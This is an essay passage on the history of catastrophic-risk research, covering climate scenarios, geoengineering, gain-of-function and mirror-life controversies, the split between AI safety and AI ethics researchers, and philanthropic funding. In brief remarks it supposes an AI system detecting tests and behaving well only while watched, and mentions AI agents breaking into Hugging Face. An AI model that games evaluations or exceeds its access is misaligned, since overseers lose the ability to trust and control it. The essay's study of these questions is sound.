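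Kemp and colleagues worried less about heat alone than about one problem setting off another. For example, a cyclone might destroy a region's power lines, leaving people without cooling when a heatwave follows. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of those places already have unstable governments. They proposed research on how climate change could cause mass deaths, how crises spread through food supplies, finance and politics, and how such dangers combine with others.

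Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic climate outcomes but denied that researchers had neglected them. They counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures. Roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts were of RCP8.5, in which the world burns far more coal throughout the century, or its successor. Burgess and colleagues considered both implausible. On a more realistic path, they expected warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100, and economic losses of about 2 to 15% in a world that would still be much richer than today's.

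They also thought apocalyptic forecasts could do harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga, 2022) raised a milder concern, that the research might make people feel hopeless and do nothing.

Each side relied on its own earlier counts, and the two counts are compatible. Burgess and colleagues showed that extreme emissions scenarios were common in the literature, but studies of extreme consequences for society were still rare. A researcher can use RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, to estimate maize yields in 2080 without asking whether a government could survive a resulting food shortage. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) made much the same point in *Reply to Burgess et al* when they objected that a high-emissions scenario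 is not an assessment of extreme risk.

Their reply also contained a weaker argument. They divided climate risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the physical impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The 99% was only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that a bad result in any one layer is enough to cause catastrophe. If catastrophe required a bad result in all five, and the layers were independent, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The true chance is presumably somewhere between, and estimating it would be a good use of the research that Kemp and colleagues wanted.

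In April 2026 the scientists who design emissions scenarios for the next IPCC assessment dropped the highest ones. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, called emissions that high implausible because renewable energy had become cheap, governments had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had grown more slowly. According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the new top scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. The top scenarios in earlier assessments led to 4.6 to 4.9°C.

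President Trump announced that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recount in *On the death of RCP8.5*. Lowering a worst-case scenario does not show that earlier forecasts failed, because a worst case is not a prediction. But Hausfather estimates that real progress on emissions explains only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old top scenario and the path that current policies imply. The rest of the gap exists because the old scenario was never very likely. Burgess and two colleagues were right about that, and one of them, Justin Ritchie, had co-written a critique of the scenario in 2017. Modellers take years to replace a set of scenarios, which explains some of the delay in dropping it.

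Kemp and colleagues were right that high temperatures do not require the highest emissions. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new highest-emissions scenario, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. Van Vuuren and colleagues had to assume, for technical reasons, that climate change would not damage the economies producing the emissions. Their scenarios therefore can't show whether warming could cause a society to collapse.

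### Crutzen's essay on cooling the planet

The best-known proposal for solar geoengineering is to have aircraft release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about half a degree in the same way. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. If the flights stopped suddenly, the Earth would quickly warm by about as much as the droplets had been cooling it, which researchers call "termination shock".

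Paul Crutzen, whose 1982 work on smoke had led to the nuclear winter calculations, argued in 2006 that scientists should study solar geoengineering. Hamilton (2012) notes in *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* that Crutzen's main reason was air pollution. Haze from factories and power stations reflects sunlight, so cleaning it up would save lives but make the world warmer.

Some scientists tried to prevent the essay's publication. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in a commentary that people had opposed it even after it passed peer review, for reasons that were sincere but not wholly scientific. *Climatic Change* published it anyway, together with responses from other scientists, an arrangement that Gavin Schmidt (2006) described as unusual in *Geo-engineering in vogue…*. The journal's editor, Stephen Schneider, had helped to deflate the first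 claims about nuclear winter.

Cicerone's comment is unusually good evidence for the third check because he made it at the time and supported publication. Many opponents worried less that the science was weak than that the method might work well enough to tempt governments, which is almost the reverse of Smalley's objection to molecular assemblers.

Lawrence and Crutzen (2017) recall in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* that researchers had done very little work on solar geoengineering before the early 2000s. They write that research projects and official assessments multiplied after Crutzen's 2006 essay. Scientists had measured the cooling caused by Pinatubo's eruption more than ten years before the essay, so its main novelty was that a Nobel laureate had said in print that the subject was respectable. But emissions had kept rising since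 the eruption, which gave people a better reason to consider an emergency measure.

### Restraint, ignorance and a cancelled balloon

"Moral hazard" is an insurance term for the tendency of insured people to take less care. In geoengineering, it refers to the worry that governments will cut emissions less if they think they can cool the planet cheaply later. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner considers the effect real and expects vested interests to exploit it, but does not accept it as a reason to avoid research.

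Experiments on the public have found little evidence of this moral hazard. In a German study by Christine Merk and colleagues, people who had learned about putting particles in the stratosphere bought slightly more carbon offsets than others, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. But the worry is mainly about governments and oil companies, and researchers can't run such experiments on them.

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and more than 60 other scholars called for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments would refuse to fund its development, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents and promise never to use it. They would also oppose treating it as a policy option in IPCC assessments. Biermann and his co-authors argued that no existing institution could fairly decide how much to cool the planet when some countries would gain more than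 others. This objection does not depend on moral hazard, and more research on droplets would not resolve it.

A year later, more than 60 climate scientists, including James Hansen, signed a letter asking for more research. *Geoengineering back on the table* (2023) reports that they expected governments to face decisions about geoengineering within decades and wanted simulations and field experiments to have tested its risks by then. An article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, goes further and argues that people who oppose research add to the danger.

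*Climate Endgame* cites an analysis in which stratospheric particles typically led to a better outcome than the warming they offset, but could make the worst outcome worse because of termination shock. The analysis also found that researchers had studied these effects too little. Both camps could use these findings, which are a strong reason not to use the method now but also a reason to study it, since a desperate government might use it without anyone's permission.

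Harvard's SCoPEx experiment would have tested a very small part of solar geoengineering. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues planned to release at most a few kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They arranged a first flight from northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment, with no dust on board. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, the flight never took place, and Harvard ended the experiment in March 2024.

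The dust would have had no noticeable effect on the climate, so the objectors can't have been worried about the flight's physical risks. They were trying to stop a programme at its first step, when stopping is easiest. That is a legitimate political aim, and people who live under a test site have a fair claim to be asked. But the cancellation means scientists know no more than before about how particles behave in the stratosphere, and a later government would have to rely on models and observations of volcanic eruptions.

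In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million of public money for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. The agency exists to fund risky projects that ordinary grant panels might refuse, so its decision is poor evidence that those panels have changed their minds. Opposition to geoengineering has also spread beyond environmentalists. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida in 2025, partly in response to a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

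### The dispute over more transmissible viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of a dangerous bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. They said the work would help show whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that an accident with the modified virus might start one. People call such experiments "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

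The quarrel became organised in July 2014, after several mishaps with dangerous microbes at US government laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group, which met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and whose leaders included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted scientists to hold off creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had weighed the risks and benefits. A rival group called Scientists for Science replied within weeks that laboratories could do such work safely and that existing rules were adequate. Its supporters included many virologists, among them Fouchier and Kawaoka.

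The virologists had the more obvious stake, since some of them would have lost grants and years of work under a ban. They also knew the laboratories best. Most of the critics would have lost nothing if the experiments had stopped, and some worked on other ways of preparing for pandemics, which might have received the experiments' funding.

The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of at least three million, which shows how much room there was for judgement. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past accidents to estimate that a high-security laboratory had about a 0.2% chance per year of infecting one of its workers. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier allowed for the extra precautions in his own laboratory and calculated that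 an accident would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

Epidemiologists and virologists had similar information about accidents and reached very different answers, so this is a very clear case on the second check. But much of the difference comes from real uncertainty about how far special precautions reduce a risk that nobody has measured directly. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for a mistake in his own reasoning, an objection that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had made to tiny probabilities in a 2010 paper. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may be too high for a laboratory with unusually good safeguards.

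The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a long study of their risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a federal panel to review new proposals, largely in private. The argument over whether the virus that causes COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan later turned a dispute among scientists into one between political parties. The virus's origin remains unsettled.

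In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and a pause elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. They missed the 120-day deadline. American policy has changed several times since 2014, while the evidence about laboratory accidents has improved only a little. COVID-19 gave everyone a much better idea of how much harm a pandemic does, which is a good reason to tolerate less risk of causing one, wherever that virus came from.

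### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth nearly always uses the same one. The proteins in every known organism, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and 38 scientists warned against doing so in *Science* in December 2024. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining their reasons.

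They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. It could then spread through the environment, perhaps with no way to stop it. They expected that building one would take at least ten years. They recommended that scientists not try, and that funders not pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

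The authors included two Nobel laureates and biologists who had worked towards synthetic cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had held a government grant for research on building a mirror cell, but gave up that goal after studying the danger. In 2014, by contrast, the people doing the disputed experiments mostly defended them. Nobody could dismiss Adamala as an outsider who didn't understand the work, as AI researchers had dismissed Yudkowsky and chemists had dismissed Drexler.

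She and her colleagues also had less to lose than the virologists. No company sold mirror bacteria, no laboratory was close to making one, and the proposed limits did not affect most of the scientists' other work. Because 38 people wrote the article together, none of them had to be the first to speak, and the *Crying wolf* experiments suggest that this makes people more willing to warn. Biosecurity specialists from outside the field also helped to write the warning, and Open Philanthropy has since helped to fund the organisation that continues the discussion.

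Scientists began to disagree when they discussed research already under way. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in 2025, scientists largely agreed that nobody should build a mirror cell, but they disagreed about which earlier steps to forbid. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on mirror molecules in China, argued in *Nature* that work on the molecules should continue. Like the virologists in 2014, he has a stake in his research continuing, but his argument is reasonable because a molecule can't reproduce.

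Opinion on mirror life changed after a new argument that other biologists could check in detail, which favours the view that academics respond to evidence. The evidence was indirect, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. Drexler's calculations about self-copying machines were also indirect, and a National Research Council committee placed them outside mainstream science. The mirror life researchers had a better-supported case than Drexler because they could cite many experiments on how immune systems recognise bacteria. But they were also asking their colleagues to give up something that hardly anyone was doing yet, whereas billions of dollars for nanotechnology were at stake when Smalley attacked Drexler's ideas in 2001 and 2003.

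## AI safety and AI ethics as separate research communities, 2017 to 2026

Since about 2017, most people who study harm from AI have belonged to one of two communities. AI ethics researchers study social harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Many AI safety researchers worry most about severe or catastrophic harm from advanced systems. Some members of each think the other is working on the wrong problems. People who study harm from AI also lack the shared training that let the scientists who warned about mirror life, most of them biologists, check one another's arguments.

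### Different conferences, words and funders

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI ethics to older research on technology and society. The field expanded when companies and governments began using software whose harms people could document. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but the worst of them misclassified darker-skinned women about 35% of the time. Two conferences for such work began the same year, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and the other on AI, ethics and society.

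AI safety's first questions came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of them into engineering problems. The field still has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, on company websites and on forums such as LessWrong.

The two communities also had different funders. Donors close to effective altruism paid for much of the early safety research, and AI companies later paid for more. AI ethics researchers relied more on universities, technology companies and older charitable foundations. Those who worked for companies could come into conflict with their employers. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. A year later she opened an independent institute with money from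 the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the words in 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Words for injustice, racial disparity and "recourse" (a person's means of challenging an automated decision) appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and words for catastrophes and "backdoors" (hidden triggers that make a system misbehave) almost only in the safety papers. Even shared words can mean different things. Safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean the problem of getting a system to do what people intend, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask which people's intentions it should follow.

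### The case that talk of extinction diverts attention

The best-known attack on the AI safety community is a 2024 paper by Gebru and Émile Torres, who also co-wrote the history that divides existential risk studies into three waves. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, and they trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm their systems already cause. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, and should build systems for defined tasks instead.

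The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a milder complaint in *Science* in 2023. AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety research, but were also cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI, but they thought a purely technical programme could not limit them, because harm also depends on the institutions that use a system and on who decides what counts as safe.

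Other critics were less patient. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and the *Washington Post*, which traced the idea of existential risk from AI to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". This is the kind of boundary work the anatomists used against phrenology. The safety community does it too when it dismisses ethics researchers as "non-technical" or as people who deny what AI can do.

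The diversion argument can hold even if extinction is possible, because money, journalists' time and space in a law are all limited. Attention to the hypothetical victims of a future catastrophe can leave less for the people who suffer documented harms, most of whom have little power. Companies may also benefit from the focus on extinction, because a product that could end civilisation sounds valuable and rules about future systems cost them nothing today.

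The argument about limited resources is better than the argument about eugenics. The history of an idea may explain who finds it attractive, but it can't settle whether people could lose control of a machine. The claim about companies fits some signers of the 2023 statement on extinction, such as Altman, who had a product to sell, much better than others, such as Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google.

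Critics have also said that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it does. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that many systems already in use fail at their tasks. This is still true of a lot of software, but since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the argument has been a weaker reply to concerns about the most capable systems.

### The case for specialised work on severe risks

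AI safety researchers reply that severe risks need methods that ordinary AI research does not supply, and that researchers must develop them before the danger arrives. Navaie (2026) makes this case in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even rarely and even when someone tries to provoke it.

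If a system passes 3,000 tests without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. Showing the same for one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose that figure for AI, because nobody has the accident records to support a specific number. He does think the evidence should be stronger where the harm would be worse or irreversible.

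Even three million tests would not be enough if the system behaved differently outside them. Unlike an aeroplane wing, an AI system might detect that it is being tested and could then behave well only during the test. Researchers therefore also want to examine how the system works internally. Fairness research was not designed to deal with systems that change their behaviour when tested.

Some engineers also say that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague to use, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the scoping argument in *Mind the Gap!*. A programmer told to make a system "just" does not know what to change. The complaint is fair for some ethics papers, but the 2018 test of photograph programs gave the companies exact error rates for each group.

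That test also shows that the two communities have more in common than their quarrel suggests. Both distrust averages because an average can hide the failures that matter most. For example, a program that is right 99% of the time could be wrong half the time about a group that makes up 2% of its users, if it is always right about everyone else.

The need for specialised work is a good argument for having AI safety researchers, but not for keeping them apart from other people who study how AI fails.

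### Early proposals to bridge the two

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that it was a mistake to split AI's effects into near-term and long-term. They said the two are connected because the rules and habits adopted for today's systems will affect how people handle later ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh's background was in existential risk research, so the argument came partly from the side that ethics researchers distrusted.

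The next year Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions: how advanced the system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. One answer doesn't determine the others. For example, a company could use an existing system to manipulate an election, with effects that last for decades.

Kasirzadeh later suggested another connection between the two fields. She distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock makes them collapse. If accumulative catastrophes count, an ethics researcher who studies disinformation is also studying existential risk. The idea is attractive but hard to test, because almost any social harm could be a step towards collapse.

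A more basic disagreement is about what "AI safety" should mean. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining it as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include research on biased hiring software. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many people in the field talk about their own work. The choice of definition has practical effects, since a funder that advertises grants for "AI safety" has to decide who may apply.

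### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine-learning conferences and the two ethics ones. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both.

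Next they drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same community. If members of two groups of roughly equal size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%.

But the method produces part of this difference. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors according to their papers, so a co-written paper counted towards the labels of both its authors. For authors with only two papers, one shared paper was half their record. Co-authors would therefore tend to have matching labels even if nobody cared which community a colleague came from. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels. Shuffling removes this automatic agreement, so the comparison exaggerates the divide. Just over half of the authors had also used terms from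 both lists.

Their measurements of distance suggest a narrower gap. They counted how many pairs of authors a chain of five or fewer co-authorships could connect.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One from each community | 16.9% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs (one ethics researcher and one safety researcher) would have been connected, so the two communities are somewhat separate. Yet a chain was slightly more likely to connect an ethics researcher to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. When chains could be up to seven steps long, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same community was no longer statistically significant.

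According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors were on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4%. The connections therefore depend on a few people, but they depend on them almost as much when the labels are shuffled, probably because a few prolific authors hold most co-authorship networks together.

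Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, company reports and forum posts. Some of the most isolated safety researchers publish only in those places, so the divide could be wider than it appears at the conferences.

### What the papers are about

In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Based on these scores, 95.4% of the papers fell into a category they call disengagement. Another 72 papers set the two fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field (1.48% against 0.34%).

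The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but a low score shows only that a paper did not discuss it. A paper about helping a program handle blurred photographs, for example, has no reason to mention racial justice. It would be fairer to compare the two communities with two neighbouring fields that nobody thinks are quarrelling, since those may also ignore each other most of the time.

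AI safety and AI ethics researchers have worked separately on some of the same problems. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) don't define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a method for detecting whether a model believes a sentence may only detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not". In both cases, a test may not measure what researchers think it measures, and working on the two problems together might save some effort. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Some methods for stopping a model from producing abusive language have made it perform worse on text by or about marginalised groups.

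In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI safety research is mainly about extinction. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Others covered monitoring, attacks on AI systems, and robots that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering, and worried that its association with extinction puts off researchers who would otherwise contribute.

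"AI Safety for Everyone", a 2025 review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, shows that most research on making AI reliable has little to do with extinction, but its search terms partly determined that result. The search covered papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in statistics. Many of the researchers it found may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The review also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people who fear extinction publish much of their work. For both reasons, it can't show what the community that calls itself AI safety mainly cares about.

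### Forums, forecasts and prizes

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four activities that hold the AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. At each stage, the student gets information, friends and career advice from the same people.

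The small AI safety community could grow without much help from university departments partly because forums partly replaced journals and career advisers took on some of the role of hiring committees. Prizes also let donors pay for arguments without a grant panel. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to 1.5 million dollars for an essay that substantially changed its estimates of AI risk. The fund collapsed with his company a few weeks later. The offer is evidence that the community was not entirely closed to criticism, though the donors would have chosen the judges.

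Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics as closely as AI safety, so their study can't show that the safety community is unusual. Ethics researchers also share values, have friendly conferences, and recommend one another for jobs. The academic disciplines that Becher described as tribes all train newcomers this way, including those whose conclusions are correct.

But the separate system has costs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's bad habits but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. One such strength is independent checking. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems safe and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. He judged the papers by himself, and the sample he chose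 was small enough that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He did not look at ethics papers, which might have done no better.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. Researchers would disclose their evidence at one of four levels, so that a company could show sensitive results to an auditor without publishing them. This would suit cases like METR's redacted report on Anthropic. But Navaie acknowledges that a company that adopts the code before its competitors bears the burden alone.

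### "Money and presence"

In 2026 Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two communities together. An academic who works on AI governance told them that the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another participant said that its attempts to connect the communities "didn't quite work this year".

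These are two people's impressions of one conference, but the survey helps explain the difficulty. Researchers from different disciplines broadly agreed about how serious four AI risks were, including human extinction. They disagreed more about methods and what counts as good evidence. Technical researchers saw less value in studies with human participants than researchers who study AI's social effects did, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. The sample probably understates the disagreement, because people who dislike the other community have little reason to attend a joint conference.

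Interviewees also described pressures that keep researchers within their own discipline. One had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computing costs less than $1,000. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about improving test scores planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Bo and colleagues do research with human participants and want more funding for it, so they have a stake in these complaints. But the difference in cost is real, and it would discourage even a researcher with no prejudice against such work.

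### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the diversion argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much each group worried about different dangers.

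The participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. Surveys of AI researchers have found the same pattern. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

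This is good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion argument, in which fear of extinction displaces people's other worries. The samples were large, and random assignment means the headlines caused the differences. But reading a few headlines differs from following the news for years, when editors also decide which stories to leave out.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also measured worry, which has no fixed total. A person can become more anxious about extinction and stay just as anxious about facial recognition, but a university with one post to fill can't give it to both a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Lazar and Nelson complained about research priorities and company staff, and the experiments don't bear on either.

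Budget shares can also be misleading. Suppose a foundation spends 10 million dollars a year on AI ethics, then receives another 20 million from a donor who cares only about extinction. The share for ethics falls from 100% to a third, but ethics researchers have lost nothing. If the foundation instead moves 5 million dollars from ethics to safety, ethics researchers lose half their funding from it. Testing the diversion argument properly would require finding out what funders and departments would have done otherwise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funders among the questions they leave open.

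## Private donors, internal critics and the choice of risks to study, 2017 to 2026

By 2017, researchers on existential risk who could not interest a grant panel could instead ask a few very rich people who already thought the subject was important for money. These donors paid for work that universities and governments had neglected, including the revival of nuclear winter research. But they and their advisers also gained a lot of influence over which risks researchers studied, and in 2021 two researchers in the field publicly complained about it.

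### Who pays, and for what

The field's best-known large donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) adds up the grants Open Philanthropy had made by 1 December 2021, using the donor's online database.

| Area | Open Philanthropy grants (millions of dollars) | Share of the three |
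|---|---|---|
| Potential risks from AI | 196 | 59% |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | 99 | 30% |
| Other work on global catastrophic risks | 37 | 11% |

Not all of the AI grants were about existential risk. Georgetown University received 55 million dollars to set up a centre on security and new technology, and OpenAI, then a non-profit, had received 30 million in 2017. Those two grants equal more than 40% of the AI total. Open Philanthropy had spent more than thirty times as much on AI as on its two grants for modelling nuclear winter, which came to about 6 million dollars.

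These totals are nearly five years old, and the sums have grown since. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about 40 million dollars in a single call for technical research on AI safety.

Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found the Cambridge centre, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several advisers to judge applications separately. The fund distributed about 34 million dollars in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The Future of Life Institute funded its first grants with 10 million dollars from Elon Musk, and later launched a 25-million-dollar AI safety programme with support from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 Buterin also gave the institute cryptocurrency then valued at about 665 million dollars, twice the total in the table, though selling such a large holding tends to lower its price.

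Governments spend much more on risks they already have agencies for. NASA's 2025 budget request for planetary defence was larger than Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk up to the end of 2021. Public money for AI safety came later. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the American programme, so a private donor's money went through a public agency's peer review.

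Private donors dominate the small field that its researchers call existential risk studies, but not research on every danger that could cause an existential catastrophe.

### New patrons, new gatekeepers

Donors did free researchers from some academic gatekeepers, because they could fund work without first persuading the scholars in a discipline. In this way they funded the Future of Humanity Institute before it had a track record, early work on superintelligence, and nuclear winter research after US agencies had mostly stopped funding it.

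But researchers who depend on one donor are exposed to that donor's preferences. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, withdrew from several small areas that together received less than 5% of its yearly grants. Those grants were a small share of the foundation's giving, but they could be most of the budget for the people working in one of those areas. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later announced that Good Ventures was willing to support work on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. It would also consider a few other topics case by case, including right-of-centre AI policy and "macrostrategy/futurism", which was close to the Oxford institute's main subject.

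In existential risk research, a couple and their advisers could stop work in an area and later restart it, whereas a discipline usually abandons a topic only through the decisions of many departments, editors and panels.

Open Philanthropy rejects most of the proposals it considers, for many different reasons, so a rejection shows little by itself. The same was true of ordinary grant panels, but their applicants could at least hope for a different panel the next year.

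### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 the field had another very large donor. The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, opened in February and had announced about $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June. Its staff resigned on 10 November, saying the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Academics who had planned posts or experiments around a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere or drop the work. FTX's creditors could also try to recover grants that had already been paid. Stanford had received about $5.5 million from the FTX Foundation and related companies, largely for research on preventing pandemics. In 2023 it said it would return all of the money, although nobody had found anything wrong with the research.

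Open Philanthropy, the main remaining donor, paused most new commitments to longtermist work that November while it reconsidered its standards. The pause came when researchers most needed its money. Governments also cut research budgets, but seldom eliminate them within a week.

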